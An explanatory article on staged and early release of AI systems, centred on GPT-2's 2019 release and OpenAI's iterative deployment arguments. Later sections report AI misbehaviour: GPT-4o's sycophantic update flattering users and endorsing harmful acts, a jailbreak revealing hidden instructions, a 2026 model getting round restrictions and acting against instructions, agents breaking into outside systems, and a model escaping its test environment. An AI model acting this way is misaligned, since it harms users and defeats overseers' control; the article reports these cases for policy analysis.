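# Early and staged release of advanced AI systems as a way of sharing risk with society

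## What early and staged release mean, and how GPT-2 was released in 2019

Through early and staged release, developers of advanced AI let outsiders use a system while questions about its risks are still open. A release is early when the developer could have waited longer. It is staged when it happens in planned steps, with time between them to find and fix problems. Some developers defend both practices as a way to share the risks of AI with society. They argue that people outside the laboratory can learn what the systems do, prepare for stronger ones, and get some say in decisions while the stakes are still low. Critics reply that most people exposed to an early release did not choose to be, that releases push rivals to hurry, and that people may learn little about strong systems from weak ones.

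Much of the vocabulary and disagreement around early and staged release dates from 2019. In February of that year OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 and at first published only its smallest version. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, but the case is complete and unusually well documented. OpenAI published its own account, and *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including people who made or undermined the decision to withhold the larger versions.

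### What counts as release

Release here means giving people outside the developer access to a system through a product, a programming interface or a file to download. Use inside the company that built the system is called internal deployment. For example, OpenAI's staff were generating text with GPT-2 in 2018, months before the company announced it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range between releasing nothing and releasing everything into six levels. Irene Solaiman had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

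| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing to use, at most an announcement or chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps over a period | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Simple use through a web page or app, on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 at its launch |
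| Downloadable | The trained model, without some components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model and every other component | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The biggest difference on this scale is between releases that keep the model on the developer's computers and releases that let others download it. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Because the developer keeps the model, it can log requests, limit usage and cut off accounts. A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Nobody can undo such a release, and people who have the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and disable safeguards such as content filters.

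According to Solaiman, the more open levels of the scale let outside researchers audit a system and keep power from concentrating in a few rich companies, but they also make misuse harder to control. Developers can separately choose to gate a hosted service, an API or a download by admitting only selected people, although anyone who receives a file can pass it on. The staged level fits awkwardly on the scale because it describes a progression through the other levels more than a distinct level of access. GPT-2, for example, counted as staged in 2019 but would count as downloadable today.

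Availability is also only part of access. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that people need resources and a usable system before they can benefit from a release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer in all these schemes makes decisions about its own interface. The paper proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead.

### "Staged" then and now

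A release can be early without being staged, as when a company publishes a whole system on the day training ends. It can also be staged without being early, if the company keeps the system private for a year and then admits users group by group.

The meaning of "staged" has also changed. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of a small GPT-2 model online, waited, and then published those of a larger one. It could not take back weights it had published, so it could only control how strong the next model would be. Since then, large companies have become much less willing to publish the weights of their strongest systems. Solaiman, charting releases from 2018 to 2022, found that closed and limited access were more common from GPT-2 onwards. When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can use the same model at every stage and gradually let more people use it or permit more uses.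 The limited previews of 2026, in which a small approved group got a model first, are staged in this later sense.

The meaning of "staged release" still varies. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it for a progression from research papers to an API and finally to the weights. Stability AI attempted something similar in 2022 by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

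The default that staged release is compared with has also changed. In 2019, AI researchers expected one another to publish models and code immediately, so staging slowed release. For a company that could otherwise keep a model private indefinitely, a first stage can speed release up. One person may therefore praise staged release for delaying access and another for bringing it forward.

### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

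GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It writes by repeating that prediction. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a passable news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. Nobody had seen a machine write this coherently at such length, but the model was erratic. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and on familiar topics OpenAI got reasonable text about half the time.

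OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version of the model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

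Shevlane's interviews reveal motives that the announcement left out or only hinted at. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, remembered colleagues warning against a release before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also remembered being in an airport a month or two later, startled by how good the invented stories about Brexit had become. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related design and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to shape how people discussed the subject before it did. They also wanted to withhold GPT-2 as a symbolic act. Cameron reasoned that progress was fast and that a field that had never practised withholding anything would be unready to do so in five years, when it might matter a great deal.

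OpenAI was trying both to limit harm from GPT-2 and to rehearse for the release of later models, and success at one does not imply success at the other. The rehearsal could have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### The plan

At first OpenAI seemed to be simply withholding the full GPT-2 model, though it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to call the approach staged release only in May, when it published a larger version.

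| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first announced as 117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first announced as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million (first announced as 762 million) | A report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models |
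| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI planned to publish one size, watch how people used it, have researchers study it along with the unpublished sizes, and use the findings to decide about the next release. For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would publish something equivalent, what uses had appeared, and how strong the demand was for good ones. In OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the intervals between releases were also meant to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to get used to trusting what it reads a little less.

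Shevlane reads the plan as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in the study of technology in which a technology has spread too far to change by the time anyone knows what it does to society. Staged release should help people learn about a model's effects sooner, while slowing its spread. But this works only if the small model is informative about the large one and nobody else publishes the large one in the meantime.

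### Who kept to the schedule

No rule required anyone to wait, so OpenAI needed voluntary restraint from developers it didn't know.

A fair number of other developers also held back their models. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company with a public commitment to open source, trained its own model similar to GPT-2 and wrote in May that it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. One person there told Shevlane that anything else would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from OpenAI's work, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 thought the worry about fake news was overdone but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad press. Facebook and Harvard researchers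 also withheld a model almost as large as the full GPT-2.

Where these companies' reasons are on record, courtesy and public relations influenced them more than any independent finding of danger did. Shevlane adds the structural reason that a company has managers who can stop a publication, and lawyers and press officers who worry about it. A university department has little power to stop its researchers from publishing.

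In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a model built to write fake news, together with a detector for such text. The team released the training code but did not make the largest generator public. Instead, it sent the generator to researchers who requested it by email, after looking up their names on Google. In September, it published the largest version too, because it said comparable models were by then available.

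### Who did not, and who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with little experience of the relevant software, spent about 200 hours rebuilding GPT-2 during a vacation. He started from OpenAI's published code, which he estimated was four fifths of what he needed. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the result unless someone changed his mind. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, who described how Russia had used social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy accepted the point about harm but still leaned towards publishing.

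Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher conceded that the model itself would do little damage, but argued that a laboratory would one day need time to make a dangerous system safe, and that GPT-2 was an early chance to make caution a respectable norm. Leahy reversed his position at once and kept the model private. It later proved much weaker than the real GPT-2, so he had withheld less than he thought. The case is a small piece of evidence that people who doubt the danger of a particular model will sometimes hold it back to set a precedent, though it took two personal conversations to persuade this one student.

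No one had such a conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University who had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and got no answer. On 20 August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that no one had publicly released a full-size model. On 22 August, Gokaslan and Cohen put one online. On most reported measures, it performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than any model OpenAI had published.

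In September Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could steer its text towards a chosen style, such as that of an online forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had cited the lack of such control as a reason not to worry about GPT-2. Salesforce's researchers argued that publishing models helped with reproducibility and defence, and that scientists cannot be relied on to regulate themselves.

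The Salesforce team also presented the decision as wider than its own because it had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions to consider but made no recommendation to release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential and gave the staff non-disclosure agreements to sign. The Partnership's member organisations took no part, so the consultation involved very little of wider society.

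### What a copy cost

Staged release could work only while GPT-2 was hard to copy, and copying it was not very hard. Estimates of the cost are rough. Shevlane puts the computing for one training run at $25,000 to $50,000, and Leahy valued his at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth of computing, but they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000, while Salesforce researchers estimated $250,000 for the original.

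Google gave the students, Leahy and the Brown pair, free computing, and the Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked Google staff for help. When Leahy told the programme's staff that his machines lacked the memory for the job, they offered him a far bigger one. They later asked the Brown students to publish quietly. Google was competing with NVIDIA to sell hardware for training large models, and every paper that relied on Google's chips was advertising for them. Ordinary marketing spending was therefore enough to wreck OpenAI's schedule, and nobody at Google had to oppose it.

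OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, took over a hundred times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and in 2020 the company offered it only through an API. Copies of GPT-3 appeared much more slowly than copies of GPT-2 had. One member of OpenAI's policy team described the API to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, the company could vet the developers who built on it, monitor how they used it, and adjust the rules as it learned. It could not do this with GPT-2 after releasing the model's files.

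### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The upper figure matches the Salesforce release in September, while OpenAI's staged release took nearly nine months. The four-to-seven-month gap was a small, early example of what is now called an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

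The estimate concerns access, and it is much harder to tell whether those months prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, but it came from people with little technical understanding and had declined by mid-May. They found no one writing code to misuse the model. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

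The absence of clear misuse during the nine-month release is weaker evidence than it sounds. Monitoring could not reach the best-resourced groups, such as state agencies, and several governments were known to have experimented with the model. For most of the period, only the smaller versions were available. The lack of clear misuse fits the view that the delay worked as well as it fits the view that there was never much harm to delay.

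Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and used it to produce synthetic propaganda. OpenAI's best detector caught text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had said in August that a working system would need 99.9 per cent or better. Participants in a Cornell University survey rated the credibility of text from the three larger models, from smallest to largest, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest model.

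The Cornell scores show the feedback loop working as intended, with evidence about one model size informing the decision about another, but no finding visibly altered the release schedule. In August, OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing people found such text had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but the same post released a larger version of GPT-2. By November, other groups had published models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision. Because those models were already forcing that decision, it is hard to credit the feedback loop with it.

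### Who should study the risks

OpenAI studied the larger models with four outside groups, which worked under contract. Cornell examined how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, Middlebury looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can still detect the text after someone has trained the model further. Under the contract template that Solaiman and colleagues published, partners could use the model only for approved research, had to update OpenAI every four weeks, and had to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

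Everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Many AI researchers resented this, especially because some journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could, and some saw the delay as a publicity stunt. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recorded the suggestion that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". She took the suspicion seriously because a developer can always use safety as a pretext for secrecy, but she thought a developer could answer it by being open about what a system can do and why it is holding the system back.

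The better objection was that withholding GPT-2 limited what people could learn about it. Thousands of outsiders will find out more about a model than one laboratory can, and someone has to study a threat before anyone can defend against it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover paper, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because adversaries would build such models regardless and defenders would have no answer. His group had asked for GPT-2 but was offered a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights or any control over how the program picked its words, so the group built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 at first and had not got access.

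The Grover team concluded that publishing generators helps the defence, because the largest version of Grover recognised text from Grover models 92 per cent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues were unpersuaded, because publication also equips attackers and because, in their own tests, a detector built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, did better than one built on a GPT-2 of similar capacity. If they are right, defenders may need plenty of a generator's output more than they need the generator, and OpenAI had published such output in May. However, when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simple detector fell to 76 per cent, and outsiders cannot study that kind of evasion without a model to retrain.

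Shevlane offered Zellers an analogy in which someone hands the public a thousand machine guns along with a thousand bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that he would not do that, but said he would still give researchers access to the guns. The analogy is fair up to a point. It shows that the case for researcher access does not depend on general release, and in 2019 the two were hard to separate because OpenAI did not trust university laboratories to keep the files secure. OpenAI's policy staff answered differently, saying that the largest unknowns were social. One of them said that an AI researcher can help with detection but has no special insight into how someone might use a text generator to topple a government.

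Shevlane concludes that the researchers expected too much from openness but were right about a weakness in the scheme. OpenAI's policy team could not do all the work itself, and in April 2019 one member warned Cameron that they were nowhere near having the research to support good decisions. By turning researchers away, the company also gave some of them a reason to build the copies that undermined its release schedule.

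### Where the views part

Commentators at the time disagreed about whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the research site fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release but stopped short of saying that OpenAI had erred. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered misuse before publishing. The events of the next nine months did not settle the disagreement, because it was less about GPT-2 itself than about what GPT-2 was an example of.

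The lessons of GPT-2's release may not carry over to stronger systems. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded both staging and research partnerships were worth repeating. But Solaiman and colleagues expected only some of the lessons to transfer to other large generative models, and years later OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution. Releasing a system, waiting for signs of misuse and then proceeding suits a technology whose first misuses are small, but it is a poor method for one whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

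People also disagree about whether society uses the time that staged release gives it to adapt. OpenAI hoped that readers would grow more sceptical during the months of delay, but in a follow-up study at Cornell, many participants noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's news stories, explained them away, and rated the stories credible because they seemed plausible.

Crootof asked whether researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh the risks of publishing, and noted that work can always be published later but never unpublished. In 2019 each developer decided for itself, and the likely targets of spam or propaganda had no say. A doctoral student who opposed restrictions on the technology told Shevlane that responsibility for solving such problems lay with "all of us, as a society". An appeal to shared responsibility can be a way to involve the public in a decision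 or to leave it with the consequences. Shevlane thought such arguments were a convenient way for researchers to disown the risks they create.

The last dispute is over whether developers will hold back models when they face competition. Companies that had little to lose by waiting did so, but two students, a software firm and a hardware vendor seeking publicity did not, at a time when very little money was at stake. There was no external enforcement, meaning a rule backed by someone other than the developer with the power to inspect, delay, block or punish. OpenAI could call other developers, such as Connor Leahy, but had almost no other power over them.

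## The case for releasing early and often

After GPT-2's staged release ended, OpenAI adopted staged release as an open-ended policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It puts each model into use before releasing a stronger one, so that the company and the public can learn from each model before dealing with the next.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for early and frequent releases in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI repeated the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. Altman and OpenAI earn money from releases, so agreement from outside the company is useful evidence. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had left to start a company that meant to release nothing before superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster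 Dwarkesh Patel that he now agreed with part of their argument.

Supporters of early release make four arguments between them: that use reveals faults that tests miss, that institutions adjust better to small steps, that people believe what they can see, and that building AI sooner leaves less unused computing power for a sudden jump in capability. Someone can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

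### Use reveals faults that tests miss

In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) repeated an earlier statement: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." Developers cannot predict everything that millions of people will try. In 2022, after two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most.

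Patel could not think of another engineering discipline that had made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aeroplanes crash less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different.

The argument is stronger for models hosted by the developer than for open-weight models. OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could do so because the hackers were sending their requests to its servers. With an open-weight model, they could have run their own copies without OpenAI seeing their requests.

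Patel's examples also have two features that AI may lack. The rest of aviation survives an air crash and can learn from it, and next year's aeroplanes will be much like this year's. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from anything it had released before. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems".

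### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was a practical test of the argument. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

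A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users tend to reward agreement, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery.

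The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers found it slightly off; nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes questions such as suicide | No bar to launch |
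| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their reactions | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon began posting examples, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator told his followers he had tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, and that he later compared them with OpenAI's replacements.

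By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the hidden instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly cite this case as support. Within a weekend, ordinary users exposed a fault that every formal check had missed, and because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could remove it everywhere in a day. The company also learned, without looking for it, that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery a safety problem as well as an irritation.

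But OpenAI could probably have found the fault without releasing the model. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. Yet nobody had built a test for it. Some experts did notice something wrong, but OpenAI overruled them based on the results of a trial release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

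The kind of feedback mattered too. The thumbs-up data came from real use, and it helped to cause the fault. The A/B test was a small staged release, and it made the fault look like an improvement because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. The feedback that worked came from people who read whole conversations and objected to them. Such feedback suits a fault that anyone can recognise in a single exchange. A model that misled its users skilfully, or harmed them over months, might have scored very well in the test and drawn few complaints.

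OpenAI responded by promising to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, to give its testers' judgement more weight, and to add an opt-in trial phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it wrote that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. These lessons are sensible, and most concern what to do before release.

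### What the cases of 2026 add

A newer case shows that a developer can learn from a model's use without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods and at first gave only to a limited group of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had not captured this behaviour.

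OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can halt them. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and they judged what it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

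OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that real use reveals faults, since no one had thought to test for these. But OpenAI found them through internal deployment, which weakens the case for public release, because a company with thousands of staff can find some kinds of fault without any customers. Staff use cannot show how strangers will misuse a model or how it will affect people who confide in it. Internal deployment also did not contain the model completely, since in one case it published work outside OpenAI against its instructions.

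More serious failures followed. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face. Altman defended the policy at a conference on 18 November 2026. According to a New York Times account relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he called the incidents lessons learned along the way and said that direct contact with reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe. However, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training that August because an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. A model can therefore come into contact with reality before any decision to release it, so a release policy alone cannot ensure that early failures stay small.

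### Institutions adjust better to small steps

Altman's main argument in 2023 concerned society more than product faults. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," he wrote, because it gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It also lets people work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience of the technology was very difficult.

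In March 2025 OpenAI tied early release to a view about how AI progresses. It had come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, where developers can learn from each system how to handle the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company had previously expected a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. On that earlier view, the only way to prepare was to rehearse by treating weak systems with more caution than they deserved, which is how OpenAI explained its handling of GPT-2.

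Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this history. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of the caution had assumed AGI would arrive in a jump. Evidence from 2019 supports his description of the method, since OpenAI said that August that partners' findings or misuse could still change its plan for the largest model. The evidence on motive is more mixed. Cameron, the senior figure in Shevlane's account, wanted a rehearsal for later systems, though a person can expect fast progress without expecting a sudden leap.

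Brundage cared about the history because readers might conclude that, if OpenAI's caution in 2019 was a mistake, the next person to urge caution has to prove that danger is close. He thought the company was building a standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and called that mentality very dangerous for advanced systems. This is a strong objection to OpenAI's 2025 statement, but not to iterative deployment itself. Brundage was defending a form of the practice in which each step is a real decision and the company can decide against release.

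The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance for now, given proper precautions. But he doubted that progress was smooth, and named GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several systems that had felt like jumps. He expected the most important jumps to come later, when methods that had kept earlier models safe stopped working.

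### When ten small steps cost less than one jump

This argument depends heavily on how fast society adapts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI will advance by 10 units of capability, and a developer can release the whole advance at once or in ten steps of 1 unit each. Between releases, society absorbs *a* units by patching software, passing laws or learning what to distrust. The harm at each release is the square of the gap between what AI can do and what society has absorbed.

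One jump of 10 units does 10² = 100 units of harm. With ten steps, the gap is 1 at the first release and grows by 1 − *a* with each later release. The sum of the ten squared gaps is the total harm, 10 + 90(1 − *a*) + 285(1 − *a*)².

| Absorbed between releases (*a*) | Gap at the tenth release | Total harm from ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 39 |
| 0.574 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 126 |
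| 0 | 10 | 385 |

Releasing in small steps cuts the harm by nine tenths if society fully adapts to each step before the next arrives, but does more harm than a single large jump if society absorbs only half of each step. The two approaches do equal harm when the fraction absorbed, *a*, is about 0.57, and most of the reduction is lost well before *a* falls that low. Early release therefore works well as a hedge against sudden change only if adaptation nearly keeps pace.

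This makes releasing often look riskier. If a company released twice as often without making each step smaller, society could probably absorb only half as much between releases. Starting from *a* = 1, total harm would then rise from 10 to 126. Neither Altman's essay nor OpenAI's 2025 statement estimates how fast society adapts.

The result assumes that harm grows with the square of the gap, so a gap twice as wide does four times the harm. If harm grew only in proportion to the gap, the jump would do 10 units of harm and the ten steps could never do less. The result also assumes that the steps are all the same size, which Trager and Mowshowitz doubt.

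The example also counts harm only once per release. That suits harms that come in a burst, as when criminals exploit a new capability before anyone has prepared for it. Other harms, such as lost jobs, continue until society catches up. If the harm recurs in every period until the gap closes, small steps cause less total harm than the jump at any positive speed of adaptation. At *a* = 0.5, the total is about 223 for small steps and 718 for the jump. Altman's argument is therefore stronger for slow social disruption than for sudden misuse.

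The example's most important assumption is that nobody adapts to a system they have not seen. If society could prepare during the nine intervals while the developer held everything back, and did so as fast as it adapts to released systems, one late release would always do less harm than ten early ones, because society would face the same final gap without the nine earlier harms. Even if society prepared at only about three quarters of that speed, the late release would do the same harm as the ten steps in their best case, where *a* = 1. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether people can prepare for AI from descriptions alone.

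### People believe what they can see

Sutskever thinks that people mostly cannot imagine future AI. He compared it to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, who can talk about it but then returns to a reality where it isn't so. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but that the experience of watching an AI do it is "incomparable". He thought that most people who work on AI had the same difficulty.

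His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had planned to go straight to superintelligence, sheltered from the market. He still saw merit in that plan, but told Patel that over the past year he had come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". If something is hard to imagine, he said, "You've got to be showing the thing." He said only that this change in his thinking might affect his company's plans. He added that any plan, including the original one, would involve gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first.

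Sutskever predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would collaborate on safety, governments and the public would want action, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". A year later, there was some support for the last prediction. 凤凰网 reported that at the conference where Altman spoke, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a large cultural shift across the industry, because models had become capable enough to force companies to think about safety in a new way. Seeing more powerful AI does appear to have changed minds at OpenAI. But its staff had seen unreleased models and incidents inside the company, so this is weaker evidence for releasing AI to the public.

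Sutskever also said that present AI's mistakes keep it from feeling powerful, which suggests an objection to early release. Releasing weak systems may teach people that AI is clumsy and that warnings about it are overblown. The memory of GPT-2 has had roughly this effect, since OpenAI itself came to see its caution at the time as excessive. Mowshowitz replied that the caution looks silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released the model in steps to test whether the worry was justified while it could still stop.

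A developer can also demonstrate a system without releasing it. Readers of GPT-2's unicorn story could see that machine writing had changed without using the model. But the developer picks the examples in a demonstration, so people may suspect a publicity stunt. Independent testers with real access could address that suspicion without a general release, though they would reach far fewer people than a free product does. That might be enough to persuade a legislature, but nobody has found a way to give hundreds of millions of people a feel for what AI can do that compares with letting them use it.

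### Building sooner leaves less computing power unused

Altman's essay originally contained another argument, which was more about when to build AGI than when to release it. AGI could arrive soon or late, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much stronger systems could be slow or fast. He and many colleagues thought the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. He wrote that an early start made coordination easier and was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the passage in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* in February 2024, but the version of the essay now on OpenAI's website omits it.

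A compute overhang is a stock of computing power well beyond what the best current AI systems can use. If developers reach AGI while chips are scarce, they can run only a few copies and must wait for more hardware before training a much larger system, which gives everyone time to react. If they reach it ten years later, when cheap chips are plentiful, they could run millions of copies or train a far stronger successor almost at once. On this view, delaying AGI makes the eventual jump in capability larger. Accepting strong systems sooner to avoid that jump makes sense only if a month spent working with them is worth more to safety research and regulation than a month spent waiting for them.

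The argument is weakest in assuming that the chips would otherwise lie idle. Lovely pointed out that demand for AI chips already exceeded supply. AI developers are the buyers, so if they had moved more slowly, manufacturers would presumably have made fewer chips. The argument is stronger against a temporary ban on large training runs that left the chip factories working, because unused chips would accumulate until the ban ended. A company that delays one product for six months adds very little to such a stockpile.

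Altman's conduct made the argument harder to accept. In February 2024, a year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Lovely doubted that he would get the money, but noted that even one per cent of it would have nearly doubled a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The essay had given more chips as a reason to hurry. Altman was either inconsistent or had changed his mind, but the original argument may still be sound.

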